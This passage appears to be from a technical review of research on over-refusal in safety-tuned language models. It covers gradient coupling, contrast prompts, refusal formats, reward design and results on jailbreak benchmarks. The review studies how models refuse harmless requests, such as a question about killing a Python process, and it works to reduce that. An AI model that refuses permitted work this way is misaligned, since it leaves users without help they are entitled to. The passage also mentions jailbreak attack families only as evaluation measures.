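DCR had some drawbacks. For both larger models, a judge model chose the DCR version's answers over the ordinarily tuned version's 46% of the time, where 50% would mean no difference. On Llama-3-8B, accuracy on OpenBookQA, a science quiz, fell from 45% to 39%.

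After the contrastive stage, gradient similarity between harmful prompts and harmless prompts that look harmful fell substantially, while other similarities changed little. This measurement is better evidence for the mechanism than the paper's proof, which reverses an inequality. The proof uses the inner product of two gradients as an upper bound on the product of their lengths, but the product of the lengths is always at least as large as the inner product.

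Another team, Chen and colleagues, got weaker results when they applied DCR to three chat models. It beat ordinary fine-tuning with look-alikes by about one point in average compliance on two of the models and did worse on the third. It also lowered safety on JailbreakBench by two to seven points. These models had already been through safety training, so the contrastive stage did not come first. Separating harmful prompts from look-alikes may be less effective once a model has learned to refuse both.

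### Harmful gradients that point the same way

Chen and colleagues found that in Llama-2-7B-Chat, gradients from different harmful prompts pointed in much more similar directions than gradients from different benign prompts or look-alikes. For 200 harmful prompts paired with refusals, ten directions accounted for 78% of the gradients' squared length. Gradients this similar reinforce one another instead of partly canceling out, as more varied gradients do.

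The team also calculated two gradients for each look-alike, one for refusing and one for answering helpfully. The gradients from harmful prompts aligned more closely with the refusal gradient. A training step that teaches the model to refuse harmful prompts therefore tends to push it more towards refusing a look-alike than towards answering it.

Their Proposition 1 states this in terms of the refusal margin, which is the log-probability of a refusal minus that of a helpful answer:

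$$m(\theta) = \log p_\theta(\text{refusal} \mid x) - \log p_\theta(\text{helpful answer} \mid x)$$

Let $g_{\text{ref}}$ and $g_{\text{help}}$ be the look-alike's gradients for the two targets, and $g_{\text{harm}}$ the average gradient on harmful prompts. Since each loss is a negative log-probability, the gradient of the margin is $g_{\text{help}} - g_{\text{ref}}$. A small step against $g_{\text{harm}}$ therefore changes the margin by

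$$\Delta m \approx \eta\,\langle g_{\text{ref}} - g_{\text{help}},\ g_{\text{harm}}\rangle = \eta\,(A + R)$$

*A* is the part of the inner product that lies within the ten main directions of the harmful gradients, which the paper calls the refusal subspace. *R* is the part outside that subspace. Under the proposition, a small enough step raises the margin if *A* is greater than the absolute value of *R*. The mathematics is straightforward, so the important question is how often this condition holds.

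Chen and colleagues checked the condition on 200 held-out look-alikes in three models after each of five training epochs. It held for 70% to 84% of them, with no clear trend over time. The margin can rise even when the condition fails, because a rise only requires *A* + *R* to be positive.

Two other results suggest that the ten directions only partly explain why refusal spreads. The directions captured 82% to 89% of the squared length of the average harmful gradient, but the median ratio of *A* to the size of *R* was only 1.16 to 1.25. So for a typical look-alike, the small part of the gradient outside the subspace mattered almost as much as the part inside. Predicted changes in the margin also correlated only weakly to moderately (0.24 to 0.37) with the changes after an actual step, which means the formula describes the general tendency better than it predicts which look-alikes will be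 affected most.

### How much counter-pressure is enough?

Proposition 1 covers only harmful prompts, but training data can also contain contrast prompts, which lower a look-alike's margin. This reference extends the calculation to include contrast prompts and gives a condition for their effect to balance that of the harmful prompts.

Let *w* be the harm weight and *v* the contrast weight, both relative to plain benign prompts. Without loss multipliers, *v*/*w* is the number of contrast prompts per harmful prompt. Let $g_{\text{con}}$ be the average gradient on the contrast prompts with their helpful answers. A training step against $w\,g_{\text{harm}} + v\,g_{\text{con}}$ changes the margin of a look-alike by

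$$\Delta m \approx \eta\,(wa - vb)$$

where

$$a = \langle g_{\text{ref}} - g_{\text{help}},\ g_{\text{harm}}\rangle, \qquad b = \langle g_{\text{help}} - g_{\text{ref}},\ g_{\text{con}}\rangle$$

Here *a* is the push towards refusal from one unit of harm weight, equal to *A* + *R* in Proposition 1, and *b* is the push towards answering from one unit of contrast weight. If both are positive, the margin does not rise as long as

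$$\frac{v}{w} \geq \frac{a}{b}$$

If *a* is zero or negative, the harmful prompts do not push this look-alike towards refusal. If *a* is positive and *b* is not, adding more of the same contrast prompts will not offset that push. The formula leaves out plain benign prompts, which add a third push that is probably weak for most look-alikes.

In the toy word model, suppose the log-odds of refusal is the sum of the word weights. Then *a* is the number of words the look-alike shares with the harmful prompt, times the probability that the model still answers the harmful prompt. *b* is the number of words the look-alike shares with the contrast prompt, times the probability that the model refuses the contrast prompt.

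In this example, the look-alike is the question about the Python process, and the harmful prompt is "How do I kill a person?" They share five words. If the model answers the harmful prompt half the time, *a* is 2.5. The table shows how the required ratio depends on the benign prompt in the training data.

| Benign prompt in training | Words shared | Probability of refusal | *b* | Minimum *v*/*w* |
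|---|---|---|---|---|
| "How do I kill a Python process?" | 7 | 50% | 3.5 | 0.71 |
| "How do I kill the lights?" | 4 | 50% | 2.0 | 1.25 |
| "How do I kill the lights?" | 4 | 10% | 0.4 | 6.25 |
| "Describe what happens when a hurricane forms" | 1 | 50% | 0.5 | 5.00 |

Training on a contrast prompt best prevents refusal of a harmless look-alike when the two prompts are similar and the model currently refuses the contrast prompt. If the model already answers the contrast prompt, it has little left to learn from it.

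The required ratio changes during training. As the model learns to refuse harmful prompts, *a* falls. If refusal spreads to the contrast prompts, their loss increases and *b* rises. Eventually the two pushes may balance. Having too few contrast prompts would then raise over-refusal to a higher but stable rate, rather than make the model refuse everything.

The experiment by Gupta and colleagues roughly fits this account. With the hardest jailbreaks, the initial push towards safe replies was about four times as strong as the push towards answering. If both kinds of training prompt were equally similar to a typical benign prompt that looks like a jailbreak, the balance condition would require about four contrast prompts per harmful prompt to keep refusals from rising at the start. Refusals rose in the experiment, where the training data had only one contrast prompt per harmful prompt.

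### Does gradient projection remove useful counter-pressure?

Chen and colleagues propose a method called GOAL, which leaves the harmful gradients unchanged and modifies the gradients of the contrast prompts. Before training, it finds the ten main directions of the harmful gradients. During training, it removes the part of each contrast prompt's gradient that lies in those directions:

$$\tilde g_{\text{help}} = g_{\text{help}} - P\,g_{\text{help}}$$

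*P* is the projection onto the refusal subspace. The method also adds a contrastive loss, similar to DCR's, at the model's final layer.

The projection does not directly stop the effect in Proposition 1, because the harmful gradients still push look-alikes towards refusal. In the balance condition, it changes *b* but not *a*. It could easily make matters worse, since contrast prompts seem likely to reduce refusal along the same directions in which harmful prompts increase it.

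The paper's Appendix L gives a way to check. When a model trains on a look-alike with a helpful answer, the part of the gradient inside the subspace changes that prompt's own margin by an amount proportional to

$$\langle P g_{\text{ref}},\ P g_{\text{help}}\rangle - \lVert P g_{\text{help}}\rVert^2$$

If this is negative, the projection removes a part of the gradient that was lowering the refusal margin. If it is positive, that part was raising the margin, so removing it helps reduce over-refusal.

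In the positive case, part of the training towards a helpful answer favours refusal. Suppose that along one shared direction $g_{\text{help}}$ has size 1 and $g_{\text{ref}}$ has size 3, with the same sign. A step that lowers the loss on the helpful answer by one unit lowers the loss on the refusal by three, so both become more likely but the refusal gains more. If $g_{\text{ref}}$ instead has the opposite sign, the same step makes the refusal less likely, and the projection would discard useful training.

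Chen and colleagues found the positive case in 70% to 76% of held-out look-alikes across three models. For the rest, the projection removed some counter-pressure or had no first-order effect. The projection tended to help more on look-alikes where the condition held more strongly, but the correlations were modest (0.24 to 0.33).

This test covers only the effect of a look-alike's gradient on its own margin. Contrast prompts are useful mainly because they protect look-alikes that are not in the training data. To learn whether projection weakens that protection, researchers would have to measure *b* between different prompts, with and without projection.

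Most of the improvement in the average refusal margin came from training on look-alikes with helpful answers. Ordinary fine-tuning on data that included them lowered the margin by 0.24 to 0.31, depending on the model, and projection lowered it by a further 0.03 to 0.06.

Compliance with benign prompts also improved. The next table shows the average percentage of prompts answered across the five benign test sets. All methods except DCR used the same 500 training prompts.

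| Model | Ordinary fine-tuning | DCR | Projection only | Contrastive loss only | GOAL (both) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-7B | 76.0 | 77.4 | 82.8 | 80.6 | 85.7 |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 85.5 | 86.3 | 87.4 | 86.3 | 90.9 |
| Llama-2-13B-Chat | 84.0 | 81.4 | 86.8 | 85.1 | 89.7 |

GOAL raised compliance by about 5 to 10 points over ordinary fine-tuning, and its safety scores were at least as high. In a blind comparison of 200 responses per method from Llama-2-7B-Chat, human annotators judged 10.0% of GOAL's responses to be needless refusals, compared with 21.5% for ordinary fine-tuning. On the newer Qwen3-8B, which already answered about 93% of the benign prompts, GOAL improved on ordinary fine-tuning by only 1.5 points.

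One control experiment casts some doubt on the explanation for these gains. When Chen and colleagues removed ten random directions instead of the ten main harmful ones, compliance fell by 2 to 6 points on every benign test compared with ordinary fine-tuning. But the model has more than a million trainable parameters, and ten random directions in a space that large contain almost none of any gradient, so removing them should have had almost no effect. Ordinary training runs usually varied by less than one point, so some other difference between the runs may have affected the results.

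### Do models represent look-alikes as harmful?

If harmless prompts that look harmful share gradients with harmful ones, the model may be failing to distinguish them. Studies of internal representations suggest that the model often has the information to tell them apart but doesn't use it when it answers.

*LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (Zhao, Huang et al., 2025) compared a model's internal states at two points in the prompt. At the last token of the user's instruction, the states for wrongly refused harmless prompts were closer to those for other harmless prompts. At the last token before the answer, they were closer to those for harmful prompts that the model refused. The state at the first point mainly reflected whether the request was harmful, and the state at the second mainly reflected whether the model was about to refuse.

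To test this distinction, the researchers took harmless prompts and added a question asking whether the request could cause harm. Shifting the model's internal state along the harmfulness direction changed its answer from "No" to "Certainly". Shifting it along the refusal direction generally left the answer at "No", even though the same shift made the model refuse harmless requests. A model can therefore refuse a request that it would classify as harmless.

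How well a model separates harmful prompts from look-alikes also varies by layer. Chen and colleagues trained a linear classifier, or probe, at several layers of Llama-2-7B-Chat to tell the two apart. They scored each probe by the probability that it ranks a random harmful prompt above a random look-alike, so 0.5 is chance. The score rose from 0.61 at layer 1 to 0.86 at layer 13, then fell to 0.68 at layer 29.

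*ProSafePrune* (Chen, Hu et al., 2026) found a similar pattern with probes trained on clearly safe and clearly harmful instructions. In early layers, the probes classified many harmless look-alikes as harmful, probably because of their vocabulary. In middle layers, they distinguished look-alikes from harmful prompts better. In deep layers, the probes again classified look-alikes as harmful in Llama-2-7B, but did so much less in Llama-3-8B. Llama-2-7B refused 38.5% of PHTest prompts and Llama-3-8B refused 10.5%. These results fit the idea that deep layers cause over-refusal, but the two models differ in many other ways.

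Changing the model's weights gives stronger evidence. *ProSafePrune* removes the components of selected middle-layer weights that move look-alikes towards harmful representations. In Llama-2-7B, this made look-alikes appear less harmful in the pruned layer and later layers. Compliance on OR-Bench rose from 11.0% to 73.0%, while the safety score on JailbreakBench fell from 96% to 94%.

Some over-refusals differ internally from refusals of harmful requests. Maskey, Dras and Naseem (2026), in *Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces*, gave Llama-3.1-8B harmless tasks involving sensitive text, such as translating a dangerous question into French. The model's representations of the tasks it refused stayed close to those of other examples of the same task, not to those of harmful prompts. The average direction from answered to refused tasks overlapped only partly with the direction for refusing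 harmful requests, with a cosine similarity of 0.41 at layer 17.

Removing the harmful-refusal direction reduced refusals of harmful prompts more than it reduced over-refusals. A task-specific adjustment eliminated the over-refusals and preserved more refusals of harmful prompts. These results are evidence against a single shared cause for all over-refusal, but they come from one model, and a translation task with dangerous content differs from a question that merely contains the word "kill".

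Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026), in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, also found many refusal directions. They compared the directions for 11 categories, including harmful requests, requests beyond a model's abilities, and over-refusals. In Gemma-2-9B, the directions typically had cosine similarities of 0.4 to 0.6. Yet pushing the model along any of them had almost the same effect, raising refusals of harmful and benign prompts together. The choice of direction mainly changed how the model worded its refusals.

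### Three explanations and how to test them

This research suggests three main explanations, which can all be partly true. The similarity between harmful prompts and their harmless look-alikes may come from pretraining, repetitive refusals may create it, or deep layers may lose the distinction between the two. In the formula for a single layer, similarity from pretraining and overlap in deep layers affect the representations *h*, while repetitive refusals affect the corrections δ.

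The stable similarity in *Discern Truth from Falsehood* and the success of its contrastive stage support the first explanation. *Why Reinforcement Fine-Tuning Enables MLLMs Preserve Prior Knowledge Better* (2025), a study of models that handle both text and images, cites earlier evidence that the relative influence of one example on another stays roughly constant during fine-tuning, and considers it reasonable to suppose that this influence is similar during pretraining. If so, gradient similarity in the base model should predict which look-alikes the model will refuse after safety training. *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* similarly found that refused benign prompts lie closer than accepted ones to the surface cues of harmful training prompts, but it measured representations instead of gradients.

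Chen and colleagues tested the second explanation by pairing benign prompts with the refusals from the harmful training data. The table shows how much of the gradients' squared length lay in the ten main directions, before and after subtracting each group's average gradient.

| Prompts and answers | Before subtraction | After subtraction |
|---|---|---|
| Benign prompts, helpful answers | 29% | 24% |
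| Benign prompts, refusals | 57% | 32% |
| Harmful prompts, refusals | 78% | 59% |

Switching the answers to refusals accounts for 28 points of the 49-point difference between the first and last rows before subtraction, but only 8 of 35 points after it. Repetitive refusals therefore create much of the common push, while the remaining concentration depends more on the harmful prompts. The cause could be their harmful content, or it could be that harmful prompts in a dataset share more topics and phrasing than general instructions do. A control group of benign prompts with equally repetitive wording would help separate these explanations.

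The second explanation also predicts that changing the answers to the same harmful prompts will change how far refusal spreads. Kim and Kim's results with explanations instead of refusals fit this prediction.

Evidence for the third explanation is harder to interpret because Chen and colleagues measured the overlap at the last token of the prompt, where Zhao and colleagues found that the internal state mainly reflects whether the model is about to refuse. Deep-layer representations of harmful prompts and refused look-alikes might therefore overlap because the model is already about to refuse both. The overlap would then be a result of over-refusal.

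Training different layers gives mixed evidence about where over-refusal arises. When Chen and colleagues applied GOAL only to layers 23–32 of Llama-2-7B-Chat, the model answered 56.0% of OR-Bench-Hard prompts. With layers 12–22, it answered 77.0%, the same as with all 32 layers. If over-refusal arose only in the deepest layers, training those layers should have worked better than training the middle ones. But changing the middle layers also changes what the later layers receive, so the result doesn't rule out a deep-layer cause.

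A more direct test would follow the same look-alikes through safety training, measuring their overlap with harmful prompts at both token positions and how often the model refuses them. If the overlap causes the refusals, it should appear before them, and reversing it in the deep layers alone should restore helpful answers. Adding DCR and varied refusals to this experiment could also test the other two explanations. DCR should reduce over-refusal even with stock refusals if inherited similarity is the main cause, while varying the refusals should do so even without DCR if repetitive refusals are the main cause.

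## Does it matter which answers the harmful prompts are paired with?

In nearly all the experiments so far, models learned safety from refusals. If the repeated refusal text is the main cause of over-refusal, developers could keep every harmful prompt at full weight and change only the answers. Kim and Kim's results suggest that it is. But over-refusal still appeared in an earlier experiment with no refusals in the training data.

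### Training without any refusals

In *Semantic Loss Guided Data Efficient Supervised Fine Tuning for Safe Responses*, Lu, Sinha and Varakantham (2024) trained four base models on 20,000 ordinary Alpaca examples and up to 1,000 harmful prompts paired with harmful answers. To get those answers, they fine-tuned each base model on ordinary instructions, gave it the harmful prompts, and kept the replies that OpenAI's moderation tool flagged. The training made these answers less likely without showing the model what to say instead.

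They compared two losses. The simpler one, NLCL, penalizes the probability *Q* that the model assigns to the harmful answer *y* to prompt *x*:

$$L_{\text{NLCL}} = -\ln\big(1 - Q_\theta(y \mid x)\big)$$

Its gradient is *Q*/(1 − *Q*) times the gradient of ln *Q*. The push on harmful answers is therefore strongest when the model still gives them high probability and weakens as that probability falls, much as in hard-example mining.

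NLCL treats all other answers as equally good, so replacing a dangerous word with a synonym lowers the loss. The other loss is based on the earth mover's distance (EMD), which is the least work needed to turn one probability distribution into another, where work is the probability moved times the distance it travels. Here the distance between two tokens depends on their embeddings, the vectors that represent them in the model, so synonyms are close together. Lu and colleagues use a simplified version:

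$$L_{\text{EMD}} = -\sum_t \Big\lVert e_{y_t} - \sum_{v} Q_\theta(v \mid x, y_{<t})\, e_v \Big\rVert^2$$

The embedding $e_v$ of each token *v* has length 1, and $y_t$ is the next token of the harmful answer. The inner sum is the average embedding of the model's predictions for that position. The loss falls as this average moves away from the embedding of $y_t$, so moving probability from $y_t$ to a synonym barely changes the loss.

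The table shows how many of 518 harmful prompts got a harmful reply. The comparison models were trained on the safe replies from Bianchi and colleagues' study.

| Model | Harmful prompts in training | Safe replies | NLCL | EMD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-7B | 1,000 | 14 | 0 | 0 |
| | 100 | 80 | 55 | 5 |
| Llama-13B | 1,000 | 5 | 2 | 3 |
| | 100 | 75 | 74 | 6 |
| Mistral-7B | 1,000 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
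| | 100 | 78 | 62 | 5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1,000 | 1 | 0 | 4 |
| | 100 | 88 | 16 | 10 |

With 1,000 harmful prompts, all three methods worked well. With 100, EMD was clearly the safest, but it had an advantage. Lu and colleagues tuned the multiplier on its penalty, which for Llama-7B rose from 0.83 with 1,000 examples to 9 with 100, so each harmful example counted for much more. They report no such adjustment for the models trained on safe replies.

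The researchers then tested the models on XSTest at several stages of training. Early on, the models refused few safe prompts but were not very safe. As they became safer, they refused more safe prompts. This trade-off followed the same curve for NLCL, EMD and safe replies. Lu and colleagues conclude that refusals in the training data are not the reason for over-refusal.

This can happen because the refusal margin also rises when helpful answers become less likely. The penalty makes answers to harmful prompts less likely, and the gradient coupling described in the previous section can do the same to helpful answers to harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones. For example, instructions for stopping a Python process start much like instructions for doing something harmful.

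A penalty alone also doesn't determine which responses become more likely in place of the harmful ones. Lu and colleagues tried adding 3,335 harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones, with helpful answers from another model, Mixtral. Llama-7B then became less safe, and when they raised the penalty to compensate, it began giving non-English answers. They blame the AI-written training data, but the Alpaca answers were also AI-written and caused no such problem. The penalty itself is at least as likely a cause, because a reply in another language avoids the harmful tokens as well as a refusal does.

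### Removing only the stock refusal

Kim and Kim started from the same collection of 2,163 safe replies, 1,922 of which open with a refusal and then explain it. A language model rewrote 256 of the replies into several versions, while the harmful prompts stayed the same. The table gives the percentage of safe prompts from XSTest and OKTest that each model then answered.

| Answers to harmful prompts | Llama-3.1-8B | Mistral-7B | Gemma-2-9B | Qwen2.5-7B |
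|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stock refusal only | 46 | 55 | 54 | 42 |
| Refusal, then explanation | 40 | 52 | 48 | 47 |
| Explanation, then refusal | 56 | 60 | 55 | 63 |
| One of 15 refusals, then explanation | 55 | 63 | 48 | 55 |
| "Thank you for asking!", then explanation | 45 | 52 | 55 | 65 |
| Explanation only | 65 | 76 | 68 | 71 |
| First sentence of explanation only | 69 | 72 | 66 | 74 |
| Explanation that names the requested action | 75 | 84 | 73 | 76 |

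Removing the refusal from the usual format raised compliance by 20 to 25 points. A one-sentence explanation, which is about as long as a stock refusal, worked about as well as a full explanation, so length does not explain the gain. The gain also held for much larger models. Llama-3.1-70B answered 71% of the safe prompts after training on explanations and 40% after training on stock refusals. Qwen2.5-72B answered 76% and 57%, respectively.

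The most surprising result is that opening answers with "Thank you for asking!" did almost as much damage on Llama and Mistral as opening with a refusal, even though the phrase isn't a refusal. It appeared only in answers to harmful prompts, so the model could learn to produce it whenever a prompt looked risky and then continue with a warning. When asked how to fix a cracked pipe, the Llama model thanked the user and recommended a plumber. Any fixed opening seems to encourage the model to decide quickly based on surface cues.

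Varying the refusal helped three of the four models, though it also raised Mistral's compliance with the harmful requests in AdvBench from 1% to 10%. The best results came from explanations that named the action, such as "Counterfeiting money is illegal" instead of "this kind of behavior is illegal". These tie the objection to the requested action, which a harmless prompt with the same vocabulary doesn't share.

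In another test, Kim and Kim added refusals only to the roughly 51 training answers whose prompts contained a chosen word, such as "shoot", and left the other answers as explanations. Across five chosen words, Llama's compliance with harmless prompts containing the chosen word fell by an average of 14 points, compared with 2.5 points for prompts containing the other words. However, compliance with harmless questions about money fell whichever word the researchers chose.

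Safety was similar with and without the refusal. Across four sets of harmful and jailbreak prompts, models trained on explanations alone complied with 13% to 20% on average, compared with 14% to 21% for models trained on refusals followed by explanations. On MaliciousInstruct, a set of openly malicious requests, models trained on explanations alone did slightly worse, complying with 3% to 6% of requests compared with 0% to 3%. When a second judge model, GPT-5.1, scored the responses, the explanation-only figure was 2% or less. However, when Kim and Kim doubled the number of harmful prompts to 512, Mistral complied with 12% of MaliciousInstruct requests and Gemma with 11%, as scored by the original judge, so omitting the refusal may not always have a negligible effect on safety.

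### Can both findings hold?

Lu and colleagues' finding that over-refusal can arise without refusals in the training data is compatible with Kim and Kim's finding that stock refusals make it worse. Kim and Kim's models trained only on explanations still refused 24% to 35% of the safe prompts, which fits Lu and colleagues' finding, though it's unclear how much of that refusal the harmful prompts caused.

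Lu and colleagues go too far in suggesting that the training method hardly affects the trade-off between safety and over-refusal. They compared two penalties with training on replies that mostly began with a refusal, but never tried training on explanations alone, which could do better even if the three methods they tested gave similar trade-offs.

### Rewards that favour refusals

In reinforcement learning, developers don't choose each answer, but the reward can still favour refusals. *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety* (Mu, Helyar and colleagues, 2024) describes an extreme case in which OpenAI trained a reward model on human ratings of several replies to each prompt. Safety data made up only 1% of its training data, but the chatbot trained with this reward model refused every benign prompt in the evaluation.

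The chatbot refused everything because its reward model was trained on unbalanced examples. Only a third of the benign prompts had a refusal among their low-rated replies, so the training data contained three times as many high-rated refusals as low-rated ones. As a result, the reward model scored needless refusals almost as highly as helpful answers. After the researchers added a low-rated refusal to every benign prompt, the retrained chatbot no longer refused everything.

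Mu and colleagues' own method skips the human safety ratings. A language model checks each reply against short statements, such as "contains an apology", "refuses" or "judges the user". The total reward adds a weighted sum of these checks to the usual helpfulness score:

$$R_{\text{total}} = R_{\text{helpful}} + \sum_i w_i\,\phi_i$$

Here $\phi_i$ is the estimated probability that statement *i* is true, and $w_i$ is its weight. The weights depend on the kind of reply the prompt calls for, so a refusal gets a reward on a harmful prompt and a penalty on a benign one.

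The table shows the results of a blind human evaluation by members of the research team.

| Training | Benign prompts refused | Unsafe replies |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness data only | 1.9% | 6.4% |
| Human safety ratings (corrected) | 15.3% | 0% |
| Rule-based rewards | 3.0% | 2.7% |

Rule-based rewards removed most of the over-refusal but also reduced safety somewhat. The method still sorts prompts into those to answer and those to refuse. When Mu and colleagues changed the ratio of the two kinds in training, safety and over-refusal again rose or fell together.

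### Judging the answer instead of the prompt

OpenAI later changed what the reward measures. In *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025) argue that training a model to judge the user's intent makes it sensitive to wording. They gave o3, an OpenAI model trained with refusals, two requests for the same technical details about igniting a pyrotechnic charge. It fully answered the one that read like an engineering exercise and refused the blunter one.

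Their method, safe-completion training, scores the reply itself. One grader gives it a safety score *s* from 0 to 1, with lower scores for more serious violations of OpenAI's policy. Another gives it a helpfulness score *h* from 0 to 1. The reward is the product:

$$r = h \cdot s$$

A reply can earn a high *h* by doing what the user asked or by declining with a clear reason and useful alternatives. Before reinforcement learning, the model learns three kinds of reply from supervised examples: a direct answer, a general answer that omits dangerous details, and a refusal with suggestions. OpenAI also rewrote its policy on illicit behaviour to judge replies by whether they would make harm materially easier, rather than by whether the user sought advice on wrongdoing.

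This matters for the harm weight. Suppose, for illustration, that a detailed answer has *h* = 1, a safe overview has *h* = 0.6, and a bare refusal has *h* = 0.1. The detailed answer is severely unsafe with probability *q*, in which case its reward is zero. Its expected reward is therefore 1 − *q*, which exceeds the overview's 0.6 if *q* is below 0.4.

Now suppose the developer wants to punish severe harm more heavily and subtracts a penalty *c* when it occurs. (The published formula has no such penalty, so its reward never falls below zero.) The detailed answer is then the best choice only if

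$$1 - q - cq > 0.6, \qquad \text{or} \qquad q < \frac{0.4}{1+c}$$

With *c* = 9, the model should switch from the detailed answer to the overview, which still earns 0.6, once *q* reaches 4%. If its only options were a detailed answer and a bare refusal, it should start refusing at *q* = 9%. The heavier penalty therefore leads to refusals only when there is no better safe reply.

### How well safe-completions worked

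Yuan and colleagues tested this on two versions of a model similar to o4-mini that differed only in their safety training. They used about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT users, which a model sorted into benign, malicious and dual-use (requests with both legitimate and harmful uses). The safe-completion version was safer on dual-use prompts and about as safe on the others, except that it was slightly less safe on malicious requests for illicit help.

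Among safe replies, helpfulness rose by more than a point on a four-point scale for malicious prompts, but only slightly for benign and dual-use ones. A bare refusal scores 1 on this scale, and safety advice scores 2. Much of the improvement could therefore come from more helpful refusals of malicious requests, and the scores don't measure how many needless refusals disappeared.

Outside reviewers compared the safe-completion and refusal-trained versions on 2,000 prompts about illicit behaviour. They rated 90% of the safe-completion replies safe, compared with 87% of the refusal-trained replies. They found the safe-completion reply more helpful in 53% of comparisons and the refusal-trained reply more helpful in 30%. The share of replies with the worst safety rating was a third lower for the safe-completion version.

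The remaining failures were also less serious. On 620 prompts about biological risks, 14.7% of GPT-5 Thinking's unsafe replies posed moderate or high harm, compared with 42.7% of o3's. The two models differ in much more than safety training, but the controlled pair showed a shift in the same direction.

### What a different answer can't fix

OpenAI used safe-completions in its GPT-5 models, but GPT-5 mini still refused more than a third of the FalseReject prompts in Jordan's tests. Some of those refusals may have been the polite redirections that safe-completion training rewards, since Jordan's rubric counts those as refusals. OpenAI's main measure of disallowed content for GPT-5.6 is the share of replies that are not unsafe, which doesn't measure over-refusal. Its later report on GPT-6 Astra, however, describes fewer refusals of harmless requests.

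Some methods improve refusals without trying to make them rarer. *ALTSTEER* (2026) adjusts a model's internal activations so that refusals include explanations and constructive alternatives, while keeping the boundary between answering and refusing. A user whose harmless request is refused gets a more useful reply, but still not the answer.

Developers of reasoning models must also decide whether safety training should judge the reasoning or only the answer. A model that avoids every risky thought may never reach the harmless interpretation of a prompt. *Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards* trained a small model, SEAR-1.5B, to think through risky interpretations and still give a safe final answer. It had the best balance of safety and over-refusal among the open models of its class and size in the comparison.

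A better answer format also can't give a model the ability to tell harmful prompts from harmless ones, which seems to depend partly on model size. In the *Beam Model Technical Report*, going from 100 billion to 501 billion parameters cut over-refusal by 48.7% in relative terms, while the pass rate on harmful requests fell by 3.1%.

Finally, some harmless users need the details that a safe answer leaves out. When asked the engineering version of the pyrotechnics question, GPT-5 withheld the figures and offered safety standards and a checklist for suppliers. That is safer than o3's full answer, but a licensed professional planning a fireworks display would have to look up the figures elsewhere.

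## How far do benign contrast prompts undo the effect?

Contrast prompts are benign prompts that resemble harmful ones, which developers add to the training data with helpful answers. They address the model's difficulty in telling harmful prompts from harmless ones, which a better answer format does not fix. In most experiments they undo much, but seldom all, of the over-refusal that harmful training prompts cause, and they usually reduce safety by a few points.

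A few contrast prompts can weaken the link between a word and refusal more than many plain benign prompts can. Suppose that 100 harmful training prompts contain the word "kill", while only two of 20,000 plain benign prompts do. The model should refuse 98% of the prompts containing the word, so it can lower its loss by treating "kill" as a sign of harm. Another 20,000 plain benign prompts would add about two more harmless uses and lower the share only to 96%. Adding 100 contrast prompts instead, like the one about the Python process, would lower it to about 50%. The model could then no longer tell from the word alone whether to refuse, and would have to use the rest of the sentence.

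Upweighting harmful prompts weakens the effect of benign contrast prompts. If each harmful prompt counts ten times as much as a benign one, 91% of the weight on prompts containing "kill" favours refusal even with the 100 contrast prompts. Restoring the balance would take about 1,000 contrast prompts.

*EVOREFUSE* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2025) found signs that Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct relies on such cues. The model refused a question about how to "bomb" a school test, but answered when the verb was "fail". It also refused to give a recipe for a "dangerous" cake that could "explode" with flavour, and those two words had an outsized influence on the refusal. These are selected examples, but they fit Kim and Kim's finding that pairing one keyword with refusals in training makes a model refuse harmless prompts containing it.

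### How researchers make contrast prompts

*HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), which describes a classifier for harmful prompts, pairs each harmful prompt with a benign one that stays on the same topic, keeps as much of the sensitive vocabulary as possible, and has a legitimate purpose. The same topics and vocabulary then appear in both harmful and benign prompts, so only the purpose separates the two.

To fine-tune a chat model on benign contrast prompts, developers also need answers to them. For *STAR-1*, Wang, Tu and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o rewrite 1,000 harmful prompts into benign ones and DeepSeek-R1 write the reasoning and answers. GPT-4o then graded each example for safety, quality of reasoning and willingness to answer. The researchers kept the 915 examples that got full marks on all three.

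The sample rewrites given to GPT-4o to imitate differ in how much a model could learn from them. One changes "How to break into a house?" to "How to break into a locked Excel spreadsheet?", which keeps the suspicious phrase. Another changes a question about poisoning someone to one about removing weeds with natural herbicides. A model can't learn from the second rewrite that "poison" has harmless uses, because the rewrite drops the word.

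A rewrite can also be too obviously harmless to make good contrast data. *The Safety Operator* (2026) describes 200 matched pairs built to test over-refusal. Its benign prompts avoid openly protective wording, such as a request for security measures to prevent a crime, because models almost never refuse such requests. Models refuse ambiguous prompts that share keywords with harmful ones about 18% to 20% of the time.

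Wu and colleagues instead apply hard-example mining to the benign side, searching for harmless prompts that a model refuses. GPT-4o adds alarming contexts, sensitive words or strong emotion to a prompt and checks that the result is still harmless. The method scores each candidate by how likely the model is to refuse it and how confident the refusal is, combines parts of the best candidates, and repeats the process. Gupta and colleagues' filter, by contrast, removed the benign prompts that their model always refused.

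López-Ávila and colleagues use matched pairs that keep the same political event or institution and change only the request, from explaining it to campaigning for or against it. Adding a verification step to these pairs did not significantly reduce over-refusal any further.

### Leaving out parts of WildJailbreak

*WildTeaming at Scale* (2024), which introduced the WildJailbreak dataset, tested contrast prompts by training with and without them. The dataset contains harmful and benign prompts, each in direct and jailbreak-style versions. GPT-4 wrote the direct benign prompts, many to fit XSTest's categories, such as words with two meanings. Language models then disguised the direct prompts using tactics from real users' jailbreak attempts.

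The researchers fine-tuned Llama-2-7B on 300,000 general examples, from which they had removed refusals, plus 200,000 WildJailbreak examples split equally among the four kinds. They also trained versions without some kinds. The table gives percentage rates of refusal on two sets of benign prompts and of attack success on three sets of harmful ones. "Do Anything Now" is a family of jailbreaks that people wrote and shared online.

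| WildJailbreak data used | XSTest safe prompts refused | Jailbreak-style benign prompts refused | HarmBench attacks | WildJailbreak attacks | Do Anything Now attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8.4 | 0.8 | 59.1 | 71.0 | 66.0 |
| All four kinds | 8.8 | 1.6 | 3.1 | 1.7 | 14.0 |
| Harmful only, both styles | 10.0 | 54.4 | 5.7 | 0.2 | 36.7 |
| Direct, harmful and benign | 6.4 | 1.2 | 1.9 | 57.5 | 43.7 |
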